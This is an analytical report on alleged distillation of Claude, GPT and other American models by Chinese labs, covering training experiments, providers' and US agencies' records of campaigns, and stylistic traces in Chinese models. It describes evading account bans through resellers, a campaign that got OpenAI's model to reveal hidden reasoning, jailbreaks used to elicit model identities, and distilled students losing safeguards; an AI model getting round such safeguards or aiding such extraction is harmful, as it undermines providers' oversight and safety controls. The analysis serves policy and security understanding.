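A teacher looks less necessary in DeepSeek's experiments on its own flagship than in the 32-billion-parameter comparison. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, with no worked examples. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the rewards depended only on whether the final answer was right and the format correct. Over 10,400 steps, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer as training went on, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how.

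R1-Zero was awkward to use, because it mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For R1 proper, DeepSeek therefore began again from the same base with a cold start of a few thousand readable examples. This makes it possible to follow what a cold start did for a model of flagship size:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (RL only) | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| R1 after the cold start | 59.0 | 71.7 |
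| R1 after its first round of RL | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 |

A few thousand worked examples took the model's maths score most of the way from 15.6 to the level RL alone had reached. But after the first round of RL, R1 was still slightly behind R1-Zero in maths, and two more stages of training put it ahead by only 1.9 points. In this case, worked examples evidently got the model to a given level much sooner and made it far more pleasant to use, but didn't make it much better at maths in the end.

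DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that the web pages used in pretraining contained "a significant number" of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that R1-Zero's base model may have learned from them indirectly. It says it didn't include them on purpose. To rule out any influence from o1-style reasoning, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1 came out. RL raised that model's score on AIME 2024 to 22.3 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that RL can produce reasoning without copied traces, but it can't rule out help from ordinary ChatGPT answers, which had been widespread on the web since 2022.

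DeepSeek's early attempts at RL without examples also failed on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. It got substantial gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) cites several later studies in which simple RL worked on small models too, so the limit was less firm than DeepSeek thought. Still, the pattern matters for the dispute over Chinese labs because the models that most need a teacher's examples are the small ones that academics use in their experiments.

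### A teacher that marks the student's own work

Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers is still the usual method when the teacher is available only through an API, according to *SODA* (2026). Newer methods have the student write its own attempts and use the teacher's text to improve them, which avoids much of the compounding error of plain imitation.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tested such a method with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, as the student. For each problem, the student writes eight attempts and the teacher writes four solutions. The teacher compares the two sets and draws up a list of 4 to 12 criteria that a good answer should meet, giving each a weight w. It then checks every attempt against the list without being told who wrote it. The reward for RL is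 the weighted share of criteria that the attempt meets:

r = Σₖ wₖvₖ / Σₖ wₖ

Here vₖ is 1 if the attempt meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't. In one example, an attempt that factorized an expression correctly but missed the decisive argument earned 17 of 22 points, or 0.77. Another attempt, with a made-up derivation and a guessed number, earned 5 of 22, or 0.23, for stating an answer. When a judge gave each attempt a single overall score, the two got 0.70 and 0.55, so the reward distinguished partly correct work from a made-up answer much less clearly.

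This training raised the student's score on AIME 2024 from 24.2 to 65.0 per cent. A simpler method, in which the teacher only scored the attempts, reached 62.5 per cent, so most of the gain didn't depend on the elaborate criteria. The researchers had also switched off Qwen3-4B's built-in reasoning mode, which lowered its starting score, so some of the gain may be an ability that Alibaba had already trained into it. Because maths answers are easy to check, a lab could have used ordinary RL on these problems without a teacher, but the main results don't include that comparison.

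In a second set of runs, the student's gains depended on the training method. The teacher this time was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, so the researchers could compare methods that use its probabilities with methods that use only its text. Before training, the student averaged 15.6 across four maths tests, while the teacher averaged 56.5. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers raised the student's average to 17.3, on-policy distillation with the teacher's probabilities raised it to 32.8, and the method with written criteria, which needs only text, raised it to 45.9.

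Hiding the probabilities is thus less of an obstacle to on-policy training than it seemed. This seems to be because a teacher's probabilities are a poor guide to whether an attempt is correct. Hong and colleagues took a fixed pool of attempts and measured how often each signal ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one. The written criteria did so 90 per cent of the time. The teacher's probabilities did so only 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, apparently because the teacher gives high probability to fluent text that resembles its own, even when the reasoning is flawed.

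With four solutions, one list and eight gradings per problem, the method would need about 220,000 exchanges for 17,000 problems, and more if the teacher checks each criterion separately. That is far fewer than the millions that Anthropic counted in the larger campaigns. In the runs with the open-weight teacher, the student had already matched the probability-based method's best AIME 2024 score after 1,600 problems, or about 21,000 exchanges by the same count.

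A lab may not be able to collect all this feedback at once. In *EvoOPD* (2026), the teacher corrects the student's answers in writing, and the most useful kind of correction changes as the student improves. A lab that trains this way has to keep querying the teacher, which gives the provider more chances to detect the distillation.

### Gains outside the training data

In 2023, the crowd workers mistook ChatGPT's style for its ability. A high benchmark score can also mislead if the student has only learned one kind of test, so results on tasks unlike the training data matter most.

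Distillation does improve students' performance on new problems of a familiar kind. The student that Hong and colleagues trained raised its score on a November 2025 maths tournament from 7.1 to 41.7 per cent. Alibaba had released the student model in April 2025, so it can't have memorized those problems in pretraining.

Gains outside mathematics are much less certain. R1's smallest student, a 1.5-billion-parameter model small enough for a phone, scored 28.9 per cent on AIME 2024, far ahead of GPT-4o's 9.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 16.0. But on GPQA, where guessing gets about 25, it scored 33.8, compared with 49.9 for GPT-4o and 65.0 for Sonnet. It was also well behind both on LiveCodeBench. The 32-billion-parameter student was more balanced, but its 62.1 on GPQA was still below Sonnet's score, while it beat Sonnet by more than 50 points on AIME.

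The student in *s1* gained 7.6 points on GPQA, equal to 15 questions. Its 1,000 training examples leaned towards maths, so some of the gain may have transferred from maths to science, but they also included physics, biology and other sciences, so this isn't a clean test. Hong and colleagues trained a student separately on science questions, again with GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher, and it gained only 0.84 points on GPQA, though the same method had added 41 points on AIME. Their student has 4 billion parameters and probably lacks much of the scientific knowledge that GPQA requires.

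These results are even harder to apply to agentic work, which Anthropic says the Chinese labs particularly wanted. DeepSeek's experience suggests that skill in maths doesn't transfer to software engineering. R1 was much better than DeepSeek-V3 at maths but, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, not much better on software engineering benchmarks, because DeepSeek had done little RL on such tasks.

Outside teachers may be more valuable here, at least for weak students. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) describes a method for training a 4-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks on websites. A model can sometimes improve by training on its own successes, but a student this small typically isn't competent enough at realistic web tasks for that to work. The method therefore uses a frontier model as the teacher, and keeps its guidance close to the situations the student encounters and the way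 the student writes. A much larger model would have more successes to learn from.

### Anthropic's unpublished experiments

Anthropic makes considerably stronger claims in the passage on distillation in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which reports three findings from the company's own research. Distillation can bring "significant uplift" in agentic work, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. A distilled model can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber operations even if the exchanges contained little about those subjects. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the student.

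Anthropic doesn't name the teacher, the student or the test, and it doesn't report the number of exchanges, the score or what it compared the distilled model with. The company has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but it is also one of the few organizations that could run such experiments with a leading model and its full reasoning traces.

Anthropic's claim about the number of exchanges is plausible, partly because it is vague. The campaigns in the same document range from about 400,000 exchanges to more than 151 million, so "fewer" could mean a thousand or a hundred million. Muennighoff and colleagues got a large gain in maths from a thousand. Anthropic doesn't say whether a small number is also enough for long coding tasks, which is the more interesting question.

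The claim about dangerous domains would matter if it held up. Anthropic explains it by general reasoning ability, which helps with nearly every task. That could well be true of a student that already knows a lot of biology and needs to learn how to use it. But traces from an open-weight model, or RL without any teacher, might make the same student just as dangerous. To show that the danger comes from Claude in particular, Anthropic would have to compare a student of Claude with a student of another model, and it reports no such comparison.

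Some public evidence on safeguards seems to point the other way. The student models that Gudibande and colleagues trained became less toxic as they saw more ChatGPT output, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. Both findings can be true, because ordinary conversations contain refusals that a student can copy, while coding and maths traces contain hardly any. A student can also learn to refuse to continue an offensive sentence much more easily than it can learn to recognise reliably which biology questions are dangerous. Distillation doesn't transfer filters that run outside the teacher model.

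However, training a model to reason may weaken its safeguards whether or not the training examples come from another model. DeepSeek tested its own models on 1,120 safety questions with its external filter switched off. DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe answers to 17.6 per cent of them, and R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model, to 25.2 per cent. An experiment on distilled students would have to separate the effect of reasoning training from the loss of Claude's own training.

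### Small students and flagship models

The students in the public experiments mostly have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has nearly 90 times as many as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen students. A bigger model can learn more from the same text, so experiments on small students could understate what a flagship gains. The largest of the alleged campaigns also collected far more data, on harder and more varied tasks, than any of these experiments used.

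The starting point probably matters more than the size, and it has the opposite effect. The student in *s1* had never trained on long reasoning traces, and its first thousand raised its score from 26.7 to 50.0. Qwen3-4B had already been through Alibaba's reasoning training, and fine-tuning on a teacher's answers added only 1.7 points. The two experiments differ in other respects too, but it makes sense that a model gains less from being shown something it has already learned. Chinese flagships in 2026 already reason at length without new traces from Claude, so the gain in *s1* is a poor estimate of what those traces would add.

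Most of these experiments also compare the distilled student only with the same student before training, not with one that had another teacher or more RL. The few comparisons that bear on those alternatives to Claude support the skeptics. *s1* performed better when trained on R1's traces than on Gemini's, and RL without a cold start made DeepSeek's flagship nearly as good at maths as the full R1 recipe did. But these comparisons are from early 2025 and mostly concern problems whose answers a computer can check. The results might well be different for long coding projects.

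A direct test would post-train two copies of the same pretrained flagship model, one on Claude's answers and the other on those of the best open-weight model, then apply the same RL to both. The two versions would then attempt long tasks that neither set of answers covered. Few companies have a suitable model and enough computing power. A Chinese lab that published the result would be admitting to distilling American models, so the test would have to come from an American developer. Anthropic may have run a similar test on a smaller scale, and it could settle part of the argument by publishing the details.

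## What providers and agencies recorded

Nearly everything public about the alleged campaigns comes from the American companies whose models the labs queried, or from US agencies that those companies share information with. Anthropic has published the most detail, in three rounds. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. On 10 June, it accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities*. In September, it gave new figures for five labs.

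OpenAI's figures cover a campaign it shut down in July 2026. OpenAI says people working for Moonshot ran a "core cluster" of the activity, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). The table also includes Google's February figure and the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. Zhipu calls itself Z.AI outside China.

### The campaigns and their size

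| Lab | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Capability sought | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Reasoning, grading, answers on censored topics | Anthropic |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Anthropic |
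| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million | Not given separately | Agentic coding, tool use | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Nearly 25,000 | Software engineering, agentic reasoning, long tasks | Anthropic's letter, in BusinessToday |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks | Anthropic |
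| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | Reasoning traces | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Reasoning traces | Anthropic |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | Reasoning traces, grading, cleaning of data | Anthropic |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Coding sessions, grading | Anthropic |
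| Moonshot, in part | July 2026 | 16,000 prompts on 24 and 25 July | Over 15,000 users in all | Hidden reasoning | OpenAI, in CyberScoop |
| None named | Reported February 2026 | Over 100,000 prompts | Not given | Reasoning in languages other than English | Google |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Since at least late 2024 | "Millions" | Not given | Reasoning, coding, agentic functions and others | NSA, CISA and FBI |

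Adding up the rows would count some exchanges twice, because Anthropic's two figures for Alibaba both include May and the first days of June. Even if the later count includes all 28.8 million exchanges from the June letter, more than 120 million remain for the eight weeks after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period the letter covered. Either Alibaba more than tripled its use of Claude after the letter, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba, but Anthropic doesn't say which.

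The totals are also a poor way to rank the labs because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days average about 860,000 a day, more than three times Moonshot's average over its three months. Anthropic gives no figure for DeepSeek's activity during the rest of the summer.

The official lists of labs also differ. Anthropic accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime, a company best known for facial recognition, but the agencies don't name either in their advisory. The agencies accuse StepFun, a Shanghai lab that isn't among the seven in Anthropic's September report. These differences may only mean that StepFun used Claude in ways Anthropic missed, or that the agencies finished their list before Anthropic finished its own.

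In a February memo to the House select committee, OpenAI linked the use of resellers to accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, according to The News, a Pakistani newspaper. The employees also wrote software to collect outputs for distillation automatically, according to passages of the memo quoted by Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. OpenAI also told the committee that Chinese university laboratories were using its models in ways that would help build competitors, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

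### How the labs reached the models

The labs mostly used resellers called transfer stations. Anthropic says these resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and also use API keys stolen from real customers. Each request reaches Claude through one of these accounts, so it seems to come from an ordinary customer. If Anthropic bans the account, the reseller moves the traffic to another. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

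At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each of its roughly 3,500 accounts would have averaged a request about every 100 seconds, day and night, which no human customer does. Use without idle periods is one of the signs the agencies tell providers to look for, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Anthropic banned the first group of accounts it traced to Alibaba, nearly 5,000 of them, and the traffic quickly moved to a second group.

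The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the labs bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. A subscription has a fixed monthly price, so a team that uses it to the limit pays much less per answer than a customer who pays by the token. A large number of exchanges is therefore weaker evidence of how much a lab valued Claude's answers than it would be if the lab had paid full price for each.

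Some labs obtained Claude's answers without sending the requests themselves. Resellers can save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, usually without telling the customers. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax wanted the conversations for training, which seems the most likely reason for a lab to hide its ownership of a reseller that sells only its rivals' models. The requests in bought transcripts came from real customers with ordinary tasks, so a provider that looks for the repetitive prompts of a distillation campaign would miss them. Anthropic's totals probably leave out most of this trade.

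The September report alleges that Chinese labs passed their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot allegedly sent Anthropic almost 300,000 requests meant for its Kimi models over ten days, mostly to Claude Opus, and showed customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. It kept at least some of these exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with requests from selected customers who used its models through outside coding tools. Xiaomi allegedly answered its customers with its own MiMo models but later ran the saved sessions through Claude.

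Real requests are valuable because they contain tasks people want done, which a lab would otherwise have to invent. But if Anthropic is right, the practice also makes the Chinese models harder to judge. Someone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service during those ten days may sometimes have been testing Claude, and responses to customers that identified Kimi as Claude may have come from Claude. Testers can avoid the problem by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves.

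Some of the relayed requests contained sensitive material. Anthropic says that one Kimi user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data about a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau were also passed on. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns in general, but it is hard to believe that it approved sending this material to an American company.

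### How the companies identified the labs

Since a transfer station hides its customers, Anthropic had to work out who was behind the accounts. In February, it said it had used IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same people on their own systems. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Request metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

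Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This shows someone was watching for the best available model, although a heavy Claude user with no interest in distillation might have switched just as fast. The metadata linking the campaign to particular employees is much better evidence, if Anthropic has read it correctly.

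Shared resellers make it harder to count each lab's exchanges. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic has to attribute each request separately to avoid crediting one lab with another's traffic. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its September attributions, but it explains the method less fully than it did in February. A lab's total could be too high if it includes unrelated customers' requests, or too low if Anthropic missed some of the accounts the lab used.

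OpenAI's case against Moonshot is weaker. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons". OpenAI isn't sure that all the activity was connected. The 16,000 prompts came from about 4,000 users, or about four each, whereas Alibaba's accounts each made hundreds of requests per day. One operator with a large supply of accounts could produce that pattern, but so could many people trying a trick that was going around. Outside researchers had also found a similar weakness, which they reported to OpenAI in August. OpenAI stresses in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that nobody broke its encryption or gained direct access to stored conversations. The operators got the model to reveal reasoning that OpenAI normally hides.

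Two providers with separate records have now accused both DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes a simple mistake about either lab less likely. Just Security treats OpenAI's February disclosure as confirming the pattern that Anthropic found. However, the providers don't work entirely independently. Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information about distillation attempts, so one company's suspicion can guide another's search. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but they don't set out the evidence behind each attribution, so their agreement with the companies adds less than independently reached conclusions would.

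### From exchanges to tokens

An exchange can be a one-line grade or a long worked solution, so the totals are difficult to compare with the size of a training set. In Interconnects, Lambert converts the February figures for Moonshot and MiniMax, 16.4 million exchanges together, into tokens. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he gets roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, about 8 to 20 times the 20 billion in Olmo 3's SFT set. Lambert considers this enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to less than 4 billion tokens.

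The estimate depends heavily on how many of those tokens Claude wrote, but Lambert doesn't divide them into input and output. In agentic coding, which was MiniMax's main interest, most tokens are usually input, because the software resends the whole task history to Claude with every request.

A hypothetical coding session begins with 5,000 tokens of instructions and files. In each of 40 exchanges, Claude writes 500 tokens and its tools return another 500, so the input grows to 44,000 tokens by the last exchange. Over the session, Claude receives 980,000 tokens and writes 20,000, for an average of 25,000 per exchange. This matches the top of Lambert's range, but Claude wrote only 2 per cent of the text. If all 16.4 million exchanges were like this, the two labs would have about 8 billion tokens of Claude's writing, less than half the size of Olmo 3's SFT set. Output would be a much larger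 share of exchanges in which Claude wrote out long reasoning, but the example shows that a reasonable change in one assumption can reduce the estimate by a factor of 50.

The September figures leave even more room for error. Anthropic's five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, which would be 1.9 to 4.7 trillion tokens at Lambert's rates, or 95 billion at 500 tokens of output each. Much of this was not meant to go directly into a training set. Zhipu made about 3 million exchanges over ten days in June and used most of them to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Labs used other exchanges to grade answers, write tasks or respond to Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers.

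Even the low figure is several times the size of Olmo 3's SFT set, although the text was split among five labs and Alibaba had most of it. Alibaba, at least, seems to have had more of Claude's writing than it could use for SFT, so its results would depend mainly on which answers it kept and how well they suited its own model. OpenAI's 16,000 prompts would come to at most 400 million tokens. That is tiny next to Olmo 3's set, but 16,000 traces is 16 times as many as Muennighoff and colleagues needed for a large gain in maths.

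The agencies are much less precise. Their phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" suggests roughly a thousand tokens per exchange, but it is too vague to support any calculation. According to Help Net Security, they say that Z.AI alone had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. Lambert's rates would give 34 to 85 billion tokens for the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to the company. The agencies may be counting only output, or only what the lab kept, or they may have chosen "billions" because it would be true whatever the exact count.

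### Checking the claims against release dates

The agencies name the American models that each lab allegedly distilled, and for some labs they also name the resulting Chinese model. An American model can't have contributed to a Chinese model released before it, so the release dates provide a simple check.

| Alleged teacher and student | Teacher released | Student first released | Could the teacher have helped? |
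|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | May 2024 | December 2024 and January 2025 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7, for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | February 2025 | December 2024 and January 2025 | Only with updates, such as the R1 update of May 2025 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | August and September 2025 | December 2024 and January 2025 | Only with late versions of V3, such as V3.2 of December 2025 |
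| Gemini 3 Pro, for MiniMax's M2 | November 2025 | October 2025 | Only with successors, such as M2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5, for Moonshot's Kimi K3 | June 2026 | July 2026 | Only in the last weeks of training |

The list for DeepSeek has the most serious problem. The NSA, CISA and FBI name twelve teacher models for V3 and R1, but at most three were available when R1 appeared: GPT-4, GPT-4o and "GPT-4 Mini", if that means GPT-4o mini. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, which would make most of the list possible. But either the list or the dates must still be wrong, because the agencies say this distillation took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after that.

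The agencies' list doesn't include OpenAI's o1, the model that R1 competed with, even though OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking o1's hidden reasoning traces, according to Lambert in Interconnects. The three teachers on the list that were available in time for R1 weren't reasoning models. DeepSeek may well have used o1, and the agencies may have left it out by mistake or because they couldn't prove it. But their list doesn't support the accusation that started the dispute.

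The list for Moonshot looks careless in other ways. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 entries. Two, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, are the official name and the nickname of the same Google image model. The list also includes GPT-3, which was about five years old and far behind Moonshot's own models when the campaign allegedly began in mid-2025. These mistakes suggest that somebody compiled model names from traffic records or software settings without working out which teacher had trained which student. They aren't a reason to think the agencies invented the campaigns.

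The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which is possible, but there was little time to do it. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 about five weeks later, on 16 July. BusinessToday reports that Anthropic disabled Fable worldwide after the US Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June, which left Moonshot even less time to collect data. A lab can fine-tune a nearly finished model on new answers within a few weeks, so Fable's answers could have improved K3 late in training, but they can't have contributed much to its pretraining or to most of its reinforcement learning.

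Anthropic's account doesn't confirm the claim either. Anthropic says only one case in its September report involved Fable, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was Zhipu's. Zhipu wanted Fable's capabilities in cyber operations, ran into the model's safeguards and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Most of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus. The agencies may know of purchases from resellers that Anthropic can't see, but for now the US government's claim is the only support for a link between Fable and K3.

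In the July campaign against OpenAI, the burst of 16,000 prompts came more than a week after Moonshot released K3. OpenAI saw only low-level activity at the start of the month. If Moonshot was behind the burst, it was probably collecting data for a later model, although BusinessToday's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* suggests that Moonshot may have used the extracted reasoning to train K3.

### Denials and interests

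China's embassy in Washington called the White House's April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The labs have been much quieter. Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's June letter, Eastland reports, although the news pushed its American shares down by more than 3 per cent that afternoon. Alibaba had a reason to answer the charge if it had a good answer, but its lawyers may well have advised it to say nothing because it was also challenging its place on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies at the time.

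The American companies making these accusations stand to gain from being believed. Chinese labs compete with them by giving models away or selling them, often at much lower prices. In the June letter, Anthropic asked for penalties on those involved in distillation campaigns and for limits on their access to advanced American computing, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model* (Avcioglu, 2026). Anthropic has long supported controls on chip exports and uses the campaigns to argue for them.

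This interest casts more doubt on Anthropic's account of what the campaigns achieved than on its count of exchanges. The count is embarrassing for Anthropic, which admits that it answered up to 3 million requests a day from a company it meant to exclude, and kept doing so after complaining to the Senate. Putting a false figure in a letter to senators would also be risky. Anthropic has more freedom in what it labels distillation and which cases it publishes.

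Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his American company xAI had also used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The agencies say Chinese labs distilled xAI's Grok, among other American models. A lab that trained on Grok's answers may therefore have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's logs would not show it.

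### From collection to training

The September report has better evidence that labs trained on Claude's answers than a count of requests could provide, because some labs also used Claude to help with the training itself. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write the software for its distillation project and to start and monitor training runs, that Zhipu used it to improve its post-training software, and that Alibaba used it to help develop reinforcement learning environments. A provider that reads such requests may see the collected answers going into a training run. Anthropic says outright that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it hasn't published the requests behind this claim.

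Such engineering help isn't distillation, although it comes through the same accounts. A lab whose programmers work faster with Claude will probably build better models even if it never trains on Claude's answers. Part of the benefit that Chinese labs get from American models may therefore come from engineering help, and the companies' figures don't separate that from distillation.

The records contain even less information about how much better the Chinese models became. The agencies claim that distillation gives labs "significantly shorter" development timelines, but they don't say how much shorter. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That criticism is fair, and DeepSeek itself said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but the agencies don't estimate what the data cost or what DeepSeek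 would have had to spend without it.

In February, Lambert judged from the count of 150,000 exchanges that Claude would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He thought the work probably came from a small team that much of the company didn't know about. Five months later, Anthropic counted 80 times as many exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks. Some of those were customers' requests that DeepSeek passed on, so the training data may have grown much less, but the count Lambert relied on is out of date.

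## Traces in Chinese models and documents

A provider has no record of what happens to an answer after it leaves its server. If a lab trained on the answer, its released model may carry traces of it, and its researchers may have written about the work. Outsiders can check both without relying on claims by Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Models that misname themselves

Chinese models sometimes claim to be American ones. A team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used jailbreaks to get past the models' instructions about their identity. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then called itself Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said that OpenAI had created it. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, Cheung takes such answers as proof of distillation.

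A model's claim to be ChatGPT or Claude is weak proof that it was distilled from either one. A model has no record of who built it, so it answers with whatever name its training made most probable. The web pages used in pretraining include many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT or Claude. *STEMMA* (2026), a study that asked models about their identity, found that those claiming another developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary web text, because people quote those companies' chatbots so often.

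American models sometimes misidentify themselves too. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini once called itself Claude Instant, and that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were more easily confused about whether they were Claude than about whether they were each other. Reasoning models did much better, naming the correct model family in 314 of 320 trials.

Sometimes a service runs a different model from the one it advertises. *Forty Questions* (2026), which identifies models from their one-word answers, concluded that a service offering Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was running Google's Gemma 4. A model that never gives another model's name as its own may still have been distilled from one, since a lab can delete the teacher's name from training data with little more than a search and replace.

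### Whose style the models write in

A teacher model's style is much harder to remove than its name. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested whether leading models can tell which lab's model wrote a text. They had 34 models from 11 labs each write about 75 short stories, news articles and op-eds. Five models then read one text at a time and tried to name the model that wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates.

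Three detectors, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, named the right lab for about 98 per cent or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For texts from the other eight labs, even Fable 5.2 was right only 35 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on Moonshot and Alibaba texts fell sharply for models released after April 2026.

| Model | Released | Fable 5.2 named the right lab (%) | Opus 5.5 named the right lab (%) |
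|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, updated version | September 2025 | 57 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 93 | 51 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 77 | 29 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | April 2026 | 89 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | September 2026 | 0 | 0 |

The three detectors attributed at least 89 per cent of the texts by Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most of those by Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax's M3 to GPT.

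A verdict of "Claude" is weak evidence by itself. When Fable 5.2 named Anthropic, it was right only 51 per cent of the time, because detectors tend to guess a famous lab when they don't recognize the writer. Fable 5.2 could hardly have recognized K3, because its knowledge cutoff is June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July. The collapse in the table might therefore be due to the detector's unfamiliarity with K3 rather than any change in Kimi.

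To find out, Desai and colleagues looked at the reasons the detectors gave. For most of the open-weight models they mistook for Claude, the detectors cited few of the features that distinguish Claude's writing. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions, and all three detectors cited the dry wit found in Claude's texts. Opus 5.5 also cited endings that return to the opening, and Argon cited dashes with spaces around them. Opus 5.5 had attributed 88 per cent of Kimi K2's texts to Claude, but it found far fewer of these features in them. A separate statistical comparison of the texts showed the same shift, so K3 and GLM-5.3 probably do write more like Claude than their predecessors did.

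Web text could account for some of this, because the web contains far more of Claude's writing in 2026 than it did in 2024. But it doesn't easily explain why Moonshot's and Zhipu's models moved towards Claude while Alibaba's and MiniMax's moved towards GPT, or why Google's models, which presumably learn from much the same web, still read like Gemini. The labs seem to have chosen different data. Answers collected from Claude are the obvious explanation for the shift towards Claude, but public collections of Claude conversations could have a similar effect, and so could another lab's open-weight model that had already picked up the style. For example, GLM-5.3 might have got its dry wit from Kimi.

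The styles only partly match the providers' records. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and Zhipu, which fits the styles of K3 and GLM-5.3. But it attributes by far its largest campaign to Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8 Max reads like GPT and has almost none of Claude's features. MiniMax's M3 is similar. The US agencies do say that Alibaba and MiniMax both distilled GPT-5. xAI's Grok 4.7 also reads like GPT, and the company's owner admits to using OpenAI's output.

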